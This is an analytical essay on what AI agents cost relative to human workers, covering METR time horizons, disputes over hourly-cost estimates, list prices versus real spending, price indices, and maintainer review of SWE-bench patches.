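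cost ratio = cost of the AI system's work ÷ cost of a person doing the same task.

If the cost of AI agents relative to human workers rises as agents take on longer tasks, the best agents will be too expensive to use on the tasks that only they can do. Toby Ord found some evidence that this relative cost is rising. In 2026, an analyst on the online forum LessWrong used data from the same source and found no sign of a rise.

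### METR's time horizon

The data come from METR's measurements of 50% time horizons. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. The agent usually works several times faster than the human. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR researcher David Rein gives examples in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Picking out the file most likely to contain a password takes a few seconds. Writing a short script to process a small data file takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. Working out how someone has scrambled part of a neural network, and repairing it, takes an engineer about eight hours.

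METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to the agent's results. A standard curve of this kind is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^b),

where t is the human time, H is the time horizon and b controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is one half. That average can hide a lot of variation. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

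In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about seven months in METR's original study. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on METR's older tasks.

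The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The horizons also depend on the choice of statistical model. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), fixing one mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

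In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. The wages for a person to do the task rise tenfold in both cases, so time horizons may be a better guide to the cost of human labor than to how hard a task is for AI.

The time people take to do a task is an imperfect guide to what it costs to hire them. Podcast host Daniel Filan points out that multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation may take about the same time for people who can do each. Fewer people can solve the equation, and they usually charge more.

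### Longer tasks or heavier spending

A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows roughly tenfold a year. The cost of running an agent on tasks at its horizon could therefore also grow tenfold a year without any change in its ratio to the cost of human labor. A commenter on a post from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, suggested comparing the doubling times of costs and horizons to check whether this ratio is changing.

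In the February 2026 post, Ryan Greenblatt separates two reasons why agents use more computation. They may be doing larger tasks, or they may be spending more on computation relative to what a person would cost for the same task. An agent that moves from one-hour tasks at $4 to eight-hour tasks at $32 still costs 3% as much as a person, but if it spends $32 on a one-hour task, the ratio rises to 27%. Developers can keep moving to larger tasks for as long as their models keep improving, but the cost ratio stops rising when the agent costs as much as a person.

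Greenblatt pictures this on a log-log graph of time horizon against budget. He expects an agent's line to run roughly parallel to the human one at first, which means a constant cost ratio, and then to flatten. A better model might extend the parallel stretch, letting the agent do longer tasks at the same cost ratio, or it might make better use of very large budgets, which gives longer horizons only at a higher cost ratio.

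Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind. The gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad was probably an exception, because he thinks it depended partly on using much more computation relative to human cost. His graphs use invented numbers, so they illustrate the distinction but don't test it.

Gundlach and colleagues found that record benchmark scores are becoming more expensive to achieve. Each benchmark they studied has a fixed set of questions, so the increase comes mostly from spending more on the same questions. Their result doesn't settle what happens with agents, which now attempt tasks that nobody would have given them two years ago.

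### How Ord reads hourly costs from METR's chart

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord asks how the "hourly" cost of AI agents is changing. He defines this as the cost of completing a task at the agent's 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. Dividing this hourly cost by a person's hourly rate gives the ratio of agent cost to human cost.

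METR's total costs were unsuitable for this because METR wants to know the best each model can do, so it keeps spending until performance stops improving, and sometimes far beyond that point. Ord instead used METR's GPT-5 chart of time horizon against spending per task. METR had run each agent once with a fixed token limit. To find the horizon at a lower budget, it counted any run that had not finished within that budget as a failure.

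If a budget c gives a time horizon H(c), the hourly cost is c ÷ H(c). As the budget increases, the hourly cost first falls, because the horizon grows proportionally faster than the budget, and then rises once the horizon grows more slowly than the budget. The hourly cost is lowest where a 1% larger budget gives a 1% longer horizon, a point Ord calls the sweet spot.

He also marks a saturation point, where lengthening the horizon by 1% takes a 10% larger budget. He says this choice is somewhat arbitrary, but it is closer to the horizons that METR reports. If the curve kept the same slope beyond that point, a tenfold larger budget would lengthen the horizon by only 26% and make each hour of work about eight times as expensive.

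These are some of the hourly costs that Ord read from the chart:

| | Lower hourly cost | Higher hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40, at its sweet spot | $13, where its final plateau starts |
| GPT-5 | $13, on 45-minute tasks | $120, on 2-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40, at its sweet spot | $350, on 1.5-hour tasks |
| Human engineer | $120 | $120 |

On this reading, o3 cost almost three times as much as a person on the longest tasks it could manage, and it failed half of them. Agents with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spots and the saturation points. Ord concludes that there is "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If they are, practical uses of agents will fall further behind METR's trend, because people will have to wait for each new ability to become affordable. The finding also fits his argument that reinforcement learning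 improves models mainly by making their answers longer.

Ord lists several weaknesses in this evidence. The chart covers only a few models, and he didn't plot hourly cost against release date or calculate a trend. Some curves turn upwards at the end because certain models don't submit their answer until the last moment, so it is hard to tell where those curves level off. He was also puzzled that OpenAI's reasoning models looked so much more expensive than those from Anthropic and xAI. METR had estimated the cost of o3 and GPT-5 from the price of o1, an especially expensive model, and Ord thought the true figures might be several times lower. A later METR chart, which uses tokens instead of dollars, shows a smaller gap between the companies.

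The unrealistic prices for o3 and GPT-5 are a serious problem because these two models account for much of the upward trend. With realistic prices, the trend might be much weaker or disappear.

### The reply on LessWrong

The LessWrong analyst used METR's records of individual runs instead of the chart. For each model, they took the tasks it succeeded at that were between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as its 50% time horizon. They estimated the cost of each run, divided it by METR's figure for the human cost of the task, and took the median of these ratios.

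For recent leading models, the median was roughly 3%. It did not rise as time horizons grew from minutes to hours, and using a narrower or wider range of task lengths did not change the trend. The result was similar at each model's 80% time horizon, the shorter task length at which it succeeds four times out of five, although o1 and o1-preview were noticeably more expensive there.

The analyst also checked whether a few very expensive successes on long tasks were driving the time horizons up. Among successful runs, the cost ratio fell as tasks got longer. Agents complete few long tasks, probably the ones that happen to be cheap, so this doesn't mean they are more efficient at long tasks. But only successes raise the time horizon, so the result is evidence against the idea that agents reach longer horizons only at ever higher cost ratios.

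Ord commented on a draft of the reply, which doesn't mean that he accepts it.

### Why the two methods disagree about GPT-5

In the analyst's data, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks that take a person one to two hours cost a median of $1.29. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour, a person would cost $180 for a 90-minute task, so GPT-5 costs about 0.7% as much. With Ord's method, however, GPT-5's time horizon reaches one to two hours only when the budget exceeds $10 per task.

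One reason is that the budget is only a maximum, so an agent with $10 to spend may finish after spending $1.29. The other is that METR fits a single curve to tasks of every length, so a success on a four-hour task raises the horizon even when the horizon is under two hours.

Suppose that with a budget of $2 per task, an agent completes 60% of one-hour tasks and 5% of four-hour tasks. A curve like METR's drawn through those two points crosses 50% at 71 minutes. With a budget of $20 per task, the agent still completes 60% of the one-hour tasks but 30% of the four-hour ones, and the curve crosses 50% at 94 minutes. Ord's method would divide $20 by 94 minutes and get about $13 an hour, even though the one-hour tasks still cost no more than $2 each.

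The analyst found this pattern in GPT-5's results. Below $1, most of the growth in its horizon came from tasks of up to 16 minutes. Above $10, tasks of 4 to 16 hours contributed most to the horizon's rise from about 2 hours towards a plateau of about 3.5 hours. The analyst also applied a version of Ord's method to several models and got hourly costs of $5 to $59, which were 9 to 64 times the median hourly cost of successful tasks near each model's horizon. An error that varies this much between models could produce a false trend or hide a real one.

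Ord's figures measure how much a user must be willing to risk on each task to get the agent's full horizon. That amount would be close to the real cost if failed runs usually spent the whole budget. Suppose GPT-5 has a $10 limit, completes half of its 90-minute tasks for about $1.29 each, and spends the full $10 on each failure. Each success then costs $11.29, almost nine times the cost of the successful run alone but only about 6% of the human price. If the limit were $240, which is what Ord's rate of $120 an hour implies for a two-hour task, the failures would make the agent as expensive as a person.

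Including failed attempts raised the analyst's median cost ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which spent heavily on tasks they couldn't do, but hardly changed it for most other models. Ord's hourly costs are probably far too high, at least for those other models.

### Progress under a spending limit

The analyst also asked how fast horizons would have grown if users had refused to spend more than a small fraction of the human cost. They define the affordable 50% time horizon as the longest task for which

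chance of passing × chance that the cost is within the limit, given a pass ≥ 0.5.

Suppose an agent passes half of all two-hour tasks, so its ordinary horizon is two hours. If it passes 56% of 90-minute tasks, and 90% of those passes are within the limit, it passes just over 50% of them within the limit, so its affordable horizon is about 90 minutes.

As tasks get longer, agents are less likely to pass them, but their passes are more likely to be affordable. The analyst therefore fitted a separate curve to each probability.

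From 2024 onwards, the time horizon doubled about every three months with no spending limit, and every 3.0 to 3.3 months with limits of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32 of the human cost. At 80% reliability, the range was 2.8 to 3.1 months. Tight limits therefore made very little difference to the speed of progress among the models that met them.

Costs can still reduce the length of task a user can afford. If a user limits a model's cost to 1/32 of a human's, or about 3%, the limit is roughly equal to the median cost ratio. A model with that median would exceed the limit on about half of its successes near its horizon, so its affordable horizon would have to be well below its ordinary one. If it were half as long, the user would be about three months behind METR's trend but would not fall further behind. For Claude Opus 4, the analyst's example, even the tightest limit shortened the horizon only modestly.

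A model has no affordable 50% horizon if, at every task length, fewer than half of its passes are affordable. A tight cost limit excludes some models for this reason, so the trend at 1/32 describes the cheaper models and is based on fewer data points.

If companies were willing to spend more than 3% of the human price, agents might do longer tasks, and the analyst argues that any such gain would come on top of the current trend. The gain may be fairly small. Greenblatt guesses that in fields where answers are easy to check, agents may go through a long stretch in which eight times the computation doubles the time horizon. Each doubling would then multiply the cost ratio by four, because the agent would cost eight times as much and the person twice as much. The ratio would rise from 3% to 12%, then 48%, then 192%. Spending as much on the agent as on a person would make the horizon nearly six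 times as long, an increase that takes about nine months on METR's current trend.

### What the 3% leaves out

The analyst's main figure counts only successful runs, while a user pays for failures too. At the 50% time horizon, there is one failure for each success. If failures cost as much as successes, the cost per correct answer is

3% ÷ 0.5 = 6%

of the human cost, before anyone checks the work. If failures cost five times as much as successes, it is 18%. The analyst's check that included failed attempts doesn't replace this calculation, because it gives the cost of a typical attempt and not the total spent for each success. A median also leaves out the effect of a few very expensive runs, which a user has to pay for like any others.

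Even the 6% figure understates the cost for someone who needs every task done. If the user can spot failures for free and pays a person to redo them, the agent's attempts cost 3% of the human price and redoing the failed half costs another 50%, for a total of 53%.

If agents in general behave like GPT-5 near its horizon, which always passes a third of the tasks, always fails a third and has an even chance on the rest, a second try raises the success rate only from 50% to 58%. The total cost falls to about 46%. At these prices, making the agent more reliable would then save much more than reducing the cost of computation. Halving the agent's cost would save about two more percentage points, while raising its success rate from 58% to 70% would save twelve.

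The costs are estimates because METR's data give only the total number of tokens for each run. The analyst multiplied that total by the average of the model's input and output prices on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models. For one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, those prices were $6 and $30 per million tokens, for an average of $18. Anthropic itself charged $3 and $15. If 90% of the tokens in a run were input, a customer buying directly from Anthropic would have paid $4.20 per million, less than a quarter of the estimate. The analyst checked the method against the exact cost of a few tasks and found it a reasonable approximation, but for Claude 3.5 Sonnet it probably overstates the agent's cost.

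The effect of scaffolds is harder to dismiss. METR chooses a scaffold to suit each model, which it notes makes costs difficult to compare. The analyst argues that scaffolds would have to change costs many times over to affect the trend, but they sometimes do. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, OpenAI's memory settings cut the amount that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote to about a sixth. However, scaffolds could hide a rising cost ratio only if they had become more efficient about as fast as the models became less efficient. In that case, a user with an up-to-date scaffold would still get the lower cost.

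The human side of the ratio is also uncertain. METR thinks its human times are probably longer than those of someone who already knows the project, because the people it hires don't. If the true human times were shorter by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the ratio would be 14% instead of 6%. It would also be higher for an employer who can hire good engineers for much less than $120 an hour. Neither would create a rising trend unless the error had grown over time.

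The most serious doubt is whether agents succeed as often in ordinary work as they do on METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic marking. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimated METR horizons with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their own internal work. The estimated METR horizon for the best models in September 2026 is 26.7 hours at 80% success. The companies' figures imply central estimates of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's work and 9 minutes for Google's, so the METR horizon is 133 times as long as the first and 177 times as long as the second.

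The comparison is rough, because Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from a general index of AI capability rather than taking it from METR's tests. Critics have also objected that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. But the gap is so large that some of it is probably real. Lower success rates would raise the cost of each success. If each attempt at a real task cost 3% of what a person charges and the agent succeeded only 10% of the time, each success would cost 30% of what a person charges.

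### Costs on newer and longer tasks

The longest tasks in the LessWrong analysis's breakdown take 4 to 16 hours, so it is weak evidence about the 27-hour tasks in METR's November results. The MirrorCode run in which Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology toolkit for $251 gives some idea of the cost of longer work. Epoch AI estimated that the same work would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. At $120 an hour and 40 hours a week, the engineer would charge between $9,600 and $81,600, so the agent cost between 0.3% and 2.6% as much. This is a single successful run, but it shows no sign that agents become expensive relative to people on tasks that would take a person weeks.

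METR's *Expenditure Horizon* experiment gives a less favourable result for agents, which lost their cost advantage over people at or before $3,000 of spending. The contest it used had no set end point, so METR could keep spending money on agents for smaller and smaller improvements until a person was better value.

A task in METR's time-horizon suite ends when the agent meets a fixed standard, so the measured cost excludes any further improvement. Agents are therefore most likely to cost only a few percent as much as a person when the work has a clear end point. In open-ended work such as research or optimisation, the cost ratio depends on when the user stops. An agent may produce the first improvements very cheaply but be a poor choice for later ones.

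## Whether published prices show what an answer costs

Most studies of what AI costs multiply the number of tokens by a published price. The LessWrong analyst did this for METR's agents, and Gundlach and colleagues did it for benchmark questions. The result is roughly what a customer would pay without a discount, though many customers pay less. This figure doesn't show how much computation the model did or what the provider spent on it.

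### Four meanings of cost

Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens of hidden reasoning and then a short reply. The provider spends 4 cents running its chips. The list price for the answer is 10 cents, but the customer has a 50% discount and pays 5 cents.

| Quantity | In this example | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Computation performed | The arithmetic behind about 10,000 tokens | The provider, and roughly anyone if the model is open-weight |
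| Provider's cost | 4 cents | The provider |
| List price | 10 cents | Everyone |
| What the buyer pays | 5 cents | The buyer and the provider |

The provider's margin is the difference between the 4 cents it spends on an answer and the price the buyer pays, and it also has to cover training and staff. A provider that wants more customers could cut its list price from 10 cents to 3 and subsidise every answer. A chart of list prices would then show AI becoming 70% cheaper, although each answer would take as much computation as before.

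The list prices of open-weight models follow computation only loosely. Many of these models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the number of active parameters is a fair guide to the computation per token. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found that models with similar numbers of active parameters can have different list prices. For many models, providers' prices cluster near the developer's own price. DeepSeek-R1 launched with an input price 96% below o1's. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, infers from this that the early premium for reasoning reflected market power, though R1 may also have needed less computation.

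Discounts can also mean that customers pay less than the list price. Zhu mentions lower rates for work that can wait, for customers who commit to a certain volume, and for large companies with private contracts. On the day of its release, one model in Zhu's data had a launch price and a standard price from its developer, and other prices from resellers. Li and colleagues estimate that choosing among providers would have cut the cost of one open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, by 37.8% compared with buying from its developer. They work for AI Ping, a service that routes requests between providers, and they didn't establish that the answers were equally good.

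Hidden reasoning raises the bill without changing the list price, and the buyer learns how much there was only after paying for it.

Evaluators often have to use one of these quantities in place of another. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) ran open-weight models on its own graphics processors but estimated their cost from the developers' list prices. These estimates make the models easier to compare, but they aren't what the study spent. ARC Prize likewise had to estimate o3's cost from the prices of other models.

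### When the model with the lower price costs more

A buyer who picks the model with the lower list price often ends up with the larger bill. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight reasoning models on twelve tasks, including competition mathematics, science questions, programming and agent work. The model with the lower list price cost more to run in 32% of the 336 comparisons (28 pairs of models on each of the twelve tasks).

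Gemini 3 Flash, for example, has a list price 80% below GPT-5.4's, but it cost 38% more to run across all the tasks, so it must have used roughly seven times as many tokens (1.38 ÷ 0.20 = 6.9).

The first version of the study, from March 2026, shows how this happens on a single AIME problem. GPT-5.2 generated 461 tokens of hidden reasoning and Gemini 3 Flash generated 11,749. Both gave the right answer, with visible solutions of almost the same length. GPT-5.2's answer cost 1.4 cents at $14 per million output tokens, while Gemini 3 Flash's cost 3.7 cents at $3 per million. When Chen and colleagues left hidden reasoning out of the bills, 70% of the reversals disappeared. The revised version adds a second cause, the number of steps an agent takes, which can be ten times as high for one model as for another on the same task.

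The share of reversals depends on which models are compared. The study's first version covered nine tasks and found reversals in 55 of 252 comparisons (21.8%). According to its published costs, 25 of the 55 involved Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model that ran without extended reasoning. These included the largest reversal, in which Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Haiku. Another 16 were between models with similar list prices, such as Gemini 3 Flash at $3.50 and Kimi K2.5 at $3.60 (the study adds the prices of a million input tokens and a million output tokens). The other 14 were between reasoning models whose list prices clearly differed.

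However, some of those 14 were large. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash cost 6.2 times as much as GPT-5.2, even though its list price was less than a quarter of GPT-5.2's. The revised version uses newer models and adds agent tasks, so its 32% may have a different makeup.

Chen and colleagues compare costs without considering whether the answers were right. A model that costs more than its list price suggests may still be the better buy if it solves more tasks.

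### The same question at different prices

The cost of answering the same question varies from run to run, even with the same model. Chen and colleagues sent each AIME problem six times to each of three models. On average, the longest run used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest, and in the most extreme case it used 9.7 times as many.

This variation matters less for a large workload because expensive and cheap runs average out. The typical deviation was 29% for a single question, which would shrink to about 3% for the total bill of 100 similar questions. It matters more for someone trying to predict the cost of one long agent run.

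The effort setting is another source of variation. For *The Price of Thinking* (August 2026), Moon tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 problems from the 2026 AIME, sending each problem five times with effort set to high and five times with no effort setting. Anthropic's documentation lists high as the default, so the two requests should have been equivalent.

| Request | Correct | Mean cost per call | Cost per correct answer |
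|---|---|---|---|
| Effort set to high | 139 of 150 | 8.0 cents | 8.7 cents |
| No effort setting | 137 of 150 | 7.0 cents | 7.7 cents |

The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The difference in cost was about 1 cent, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 2.0 cents, but this doesn't show that explicitly asking for the default raises the cost. Moon always queued the explicit request first, so conditions on Anthropic's servers may have differed, and the median costs were almost the same.

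A single answer accounts for about a quarter of the gap. On problem 11, four of the explicit requests produced a wrong answer for less than a tenth of a cent, and the fifth produced the right one for 39 cents. All five requests without a setting produced the cheap wrong answer.

Moon also found that models default to different effort levels when the setting is left out. The GPT-5.6 models default to medium and Claude Fable 5 defaults to high. A tester who runs every model at its default is therefore comparing different amounts of reasoning, and the cost figures will partly reflect each company's choice of default.

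For agents, a higher effort setting can cost much more without improving the score. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict the results of laboratory experiments. GPT-6 Astra cost a median of 5.3 times as much at maximum effort as at medium effort on the same task, and scored no higher. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that agents at high effort use far more tokens even on tasks they can solve at low effort. Switching reasoning off could also make agents take longer routes and reread so much text that they cost more than at any other setting.

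### Why re-read text costs less

An agent rereads the record at every step, so long runs would be very expensive if the provider charged the full input price each time. When a model reads text, it computes and stores intermediate results for each token. If the next request begins with the same text, the provider can load those results instead of computing them again, which is called prompt caching. The provider then charges a lower rate for that part of the input, reflecting a real reduction in computation, though some providers also charge for storing the results.

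Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and adds 5,000 tokens to its record at each one. In total it reads

5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 1.05 million tokens,

although the finished record contains only 100,000. At $5 per million tokens, the input would cost $5.25. If the 950,000 re-read tokens cost a tenth of the normal rate, it costs $0.98, less than a fifth as much.

The effect was about this large in Tu and colleagues' experiments, which gave each agent up to eight hours per task. Between 80% and 99% of the agents' input tokens came from the cache. Charging full price for every input token would have multiplied the mean cost per run by 3.2 for Claude Fable 5.1 and by 9.5 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Ignoring the cache distorts comparisons between models as well as the total bill. With caching, the mean run cost about 165 times as much with Fable 5.1 as with DeepSeek ($36.42 against $0.22). Without it,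 the ratio would have been about 56.

The LessWrong analyst estimated the cost of METR's agents without using a separate rate for cached text. If those agents reread their records in the same way, the true ratio of AI cost to human cost was probably below the analyst's 3%, at least for customers whose provider offered caching.

Caching can also determine which way of running an agent is cheaper. *Think or Remember* (2026) compares agents that keep their earlier reasoning in the record with agents that delete it. Deleting it leaves less to read, but the provider must reprocess the text after the deletion because that text no longer matches what is stored. In 103 matched cases, deleting the reasoning was cheaper when the provider reused nothing, and more expensive when it reused everything it could, including text the model wrote. A cost comparison between two scaffolds may therefore reverse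 under a different caching policy.

### Zhu's price index

Anyone can collect list prices, which is their one advantage over the other quantities. Zhu's November 2026 index links 21,024 monthly prices from 86 providers to a capability scale based on 4,605 benchmark scores. Zhu uses it to estimate how fast the price per token fell between January 2025 and July 2026, and the estimate depends heavily on how one adjusts for improvements in the models.

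A matched-model index follows the price of each model from one month to the next. Suppose model X costs $10 per million tokens all year, and in June a much better model goes on sale, also at $10. Neither price changes, so the index stays flat even though $10 now buys more. By this method, prices fell about 7% a year (0.07 in logs). The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models to track software prices, so official statistics may miss most of the improvement in AI.

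A quality-adjusted index estimates what a given level of capability costs each month. Zhu fitted the equation

log(price) = a + b × capability + month effect.

Here b is how much more buyers pay for a more capable model, and the change in the month effect is the change in price at constant capability. The month effect fell by 0.51 a year in logs, so prices at constant capability fell by about 40% a year (e^−0.51 ≈ 0.60), with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

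The whole decline in the index came from better models. The average list price rose by 0.07 log points a year, but gains in capability lowered the index by 0.58, for a net fall of 0.51 a year. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index shows no fall from January to July 2026, though seven months are too few to rule one out.

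The capability scale is the weakest part of the method. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones behaved differently for models from different years, possibly because the questions had leaked into training data. When Zhu removed those six and rebuilt the scale, the order of the models barely changed (rank correlation 0.998), but the estimated rate of decline changed much more. The table gives the yearly decline in logs under three ways of handling errors in the capability estimates.

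| Method | All ten benchmarks | Without the suspect six |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu's main method | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Correcting for errors by regression calibration | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Treating the estimates as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 |

A ranking shows only which model is better, but the index also depends on how much better it is. Under the last two methods, a given step in capability on the new scale corresponded to only about half as large a difference in price, so the same improvement counted for about half as much. Under the main method, the change from 0.51 to 0.34 is small enough to be chance. Zhu doesn't know which method is right, so the plausible range is 0.34 to 0.89, or 29% to 59% a year.

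An earlier version of the study reported that the price per completed task had stopped falling. Zhu withdrew that result in November because the data can't show whether the price rose or fell. Zhu calculated the price per task by multiplying each model's list price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tasks. Artificial Analysis had counted those tokens only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu applied the same count to every earlier month. The three resulting estimates are a rise of 0.31, a rise of 0.79 and a fall of 0.48 a year in logs, and all three intervals include zero.

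None of those intervals includes a fall of 2.56 a year in logs, which is equivalent to Epoch AI's thirteenfold fall. However, Zhu's data can't test Epoch AI's figure, because they cover only 14 of the 87 models on its cost frontier and so leave out most of the models that made old scores cheaper to reach. The data also include only one token count per model, so they can't show what a buyer saves by choosing a lower effort setting, whereas Emberson and Roodman looked for the cheapest combination of model and setting.

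### Why the published rates differ

The studies of falling prices measure different things over different periods. The table converts their main results to yearly factors, so 2 times means the price halved in a year.

| Study | What it measures | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues, Epoch AI | Lowest price per token of any model that matches a fixed score | Three years to March 2025 | 9 to 900 times |
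| Erol and colleagues | Lowest cost of solving a problem, with a human expert as the fallback | May 2024 to January 2025 | 3 times (AIME) and 25 times (MATH-500) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a given score, from a line fitted through frontier models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 4.7 to 11.7 times |
| Emberson and Roodman | Lowest cost of a whole answer at a fixed score, with any model or effort setting | 2023 to 2026 | 13 times on average |
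| Zhu, matched-model | List price per token of the same model | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07 times |
| Zhu, quality-adjusted | Typical list price per token at constant capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times (1.4 to 2.4 across methods) |
| Zhu, per completed task | List price multiplied by output tokens per task, at constant capability | April 2025 to July 2026 | Not established |

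An invented market shows how much these methods can differ on the same facts. In January the only model, X, scores 60% and costs $10 per million tokens. It uses 10,000 tokens per answer, so an answer costs 10 cents. By December X hasn't changed, but two more models are on sale. Y scores 75% and also costs $10 per million tokens. Z scores 60% and costs $1 per million, but it uses 20,000 tokens per answer, so an answer costs 2 cents.

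At a score of 60%, the lowest price per token has fallen tenfold and the lowest price per answer has fallen fivefold. A matched-model index shows no change. A regression like Zhu's gives a 3.2-fold fall because X and Z are equally capable and the geometric mean of their prices is $3.16.

Following the cheapest model rather than the typical one explains only part of the gap between Epoch AI and Zhu. Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models above a set level of capability, and it fell only 1.6-fold or 2.3-fold a year, depending on the level. Several models had already passed those levels in January 2025, whereas in Epoch AI's data prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score. A price per token also misses any saving from shorter answers. Leaked questions can lower the price of a fixed score on one benchmark, while a scale built from many benchmarks is less sensitive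 to any one of them.

Gundlach and colleagues report lower figures than Cottier, which they attribute partly to the extra tokens that reasoning models use. They also had almost ten times as many models for each benchmark. In Erol and colleagues' study, the cost on AIME probably fell slowly because any problem that no model could solve was still counted at the price of a human expert.

The relevant rate depends on how a buyer chooses models. For someone who has a fixed task and will switch to whichever model does it most cheaply, it is Epoch AI's thirteenfold fall, with some allowance for contaminated benchmarks. The list price has hardly changed for a company that has built its product around one model and stays with it.

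### What evaluators would have to publish

Evaluators could resolve much of this disagreement by publishing token counts as well as dollar amounts. For each attempt, they would need to report the number of new input, cached input, hidden reasoning and visible output tokens, and whether the attempt succeeded. Anyone could then recalculate the bill with another provider's prices, with or without caching. ARC Prize's token totals for o3 are useful for this reason, even though its dollar estimates kept changing.

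They would also need to name the provider, the exact model version, the date and the effort setting, and say whether they chose that setting themselves. Running each task several times would show how much the cost varies.

Finding a trend in the price per completed task requires repeating the same measurements over time. Zhu recommends counting tokens every month. The tester would have to run old and new models, each at several effort settings. Some of the tasks should be private, so that leaked questions don't distort the trend.

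This would show what buyers pay at list prices, but not what providers spend. For open-weight models, testers could rent chips, run the model at a realistic load and publish the cost per answer. For closed models, Chen and colleagues ask providers to give customers a cost breakdown for each request. That would make bills easier to predict but wouldn't reveal the provider's profit margin. Unless the companies publish their costs, outsiders can't tell how much of a price cut comes from a more efficient model and how much from a smaller profit.

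## What coding agents cost in real software work

A company that uses a coding agent pays for tokens and for the people who describe the task, wait for the agent, read its code, fix the faults and maintain the code for years. Coding benchmarks measure almost none of this human work. On METR's tasks, running the agent cost only about 3% of what it would cost to pay a human to do them, so the human work around the agent can easily cost more than the agent itself.

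### What counts as a solved task

On SWE-bench Verified, the agent gets a description of a real bug and a copy of the code from before the bug was fixed. It edits the code without seeing the tests used to grade its work. The task counts as solved if those tests pass.

The tests come from the pull request that contained the human fix. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared project, which the project's maintainers either merge into the main code or send back for more work. OpenAI points out that these tests check one specific change, so they can reject a different solution that is equally good. Some tests also fail for technical reasons. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its systems, and OpenAI tested GPT-5 on only 477. These exclusions can change a score by a few points at most.

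The opposite error, accepting flawed code because it passes the tests, is probably worse for users. Code can pass every test and still be hard to read, ignore the project's conventions or break something that no test covers.

### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark to review 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches covered 95 of the 500 tasks, and about nine in ten had passed the tests. The maintainers said whether they would merge each patch or request changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

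Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR had them review 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and they accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into a score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points, which is closer to what a user would face if their own reviewers were this strict.

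Some rejected patches had poor style, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the bug. Even when METR also counted every patch that a maintainer rated at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, the models' scores were only about half of their test scores, so many of the rejected patches needed more than minor cleanup.

This doesn't show that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because each had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise a patch after hearing the maintainer's objections. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The models are also more than a year old. Acceptance rates seemed to improve more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not statistically significant when METR included only record-setting models.

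Little price data is available for SWE-bench Verified, and it covers the cost of passing tests. If maintainers accept half of the patches that pass, each accepted patch costs twice as much in tokens as each passing patch, excluding any pay for the maintainers.

### The cost of checking every attempt

Suppose an engineer reviews every attempt at a cost of r, whether or not it turns out to be any good. If an attempt costs c and the engineer accepts a share p of them, then

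cost per accepted result = (c + r) ÷ p.

For the earlier systems A ($0.50 an attempt, 60% success) and B ($3.00 an attempt, 75% success), this gives

A: ($0.50 + r) ÷ 0.60

B: ($3.00 + r) ÷ 0.75

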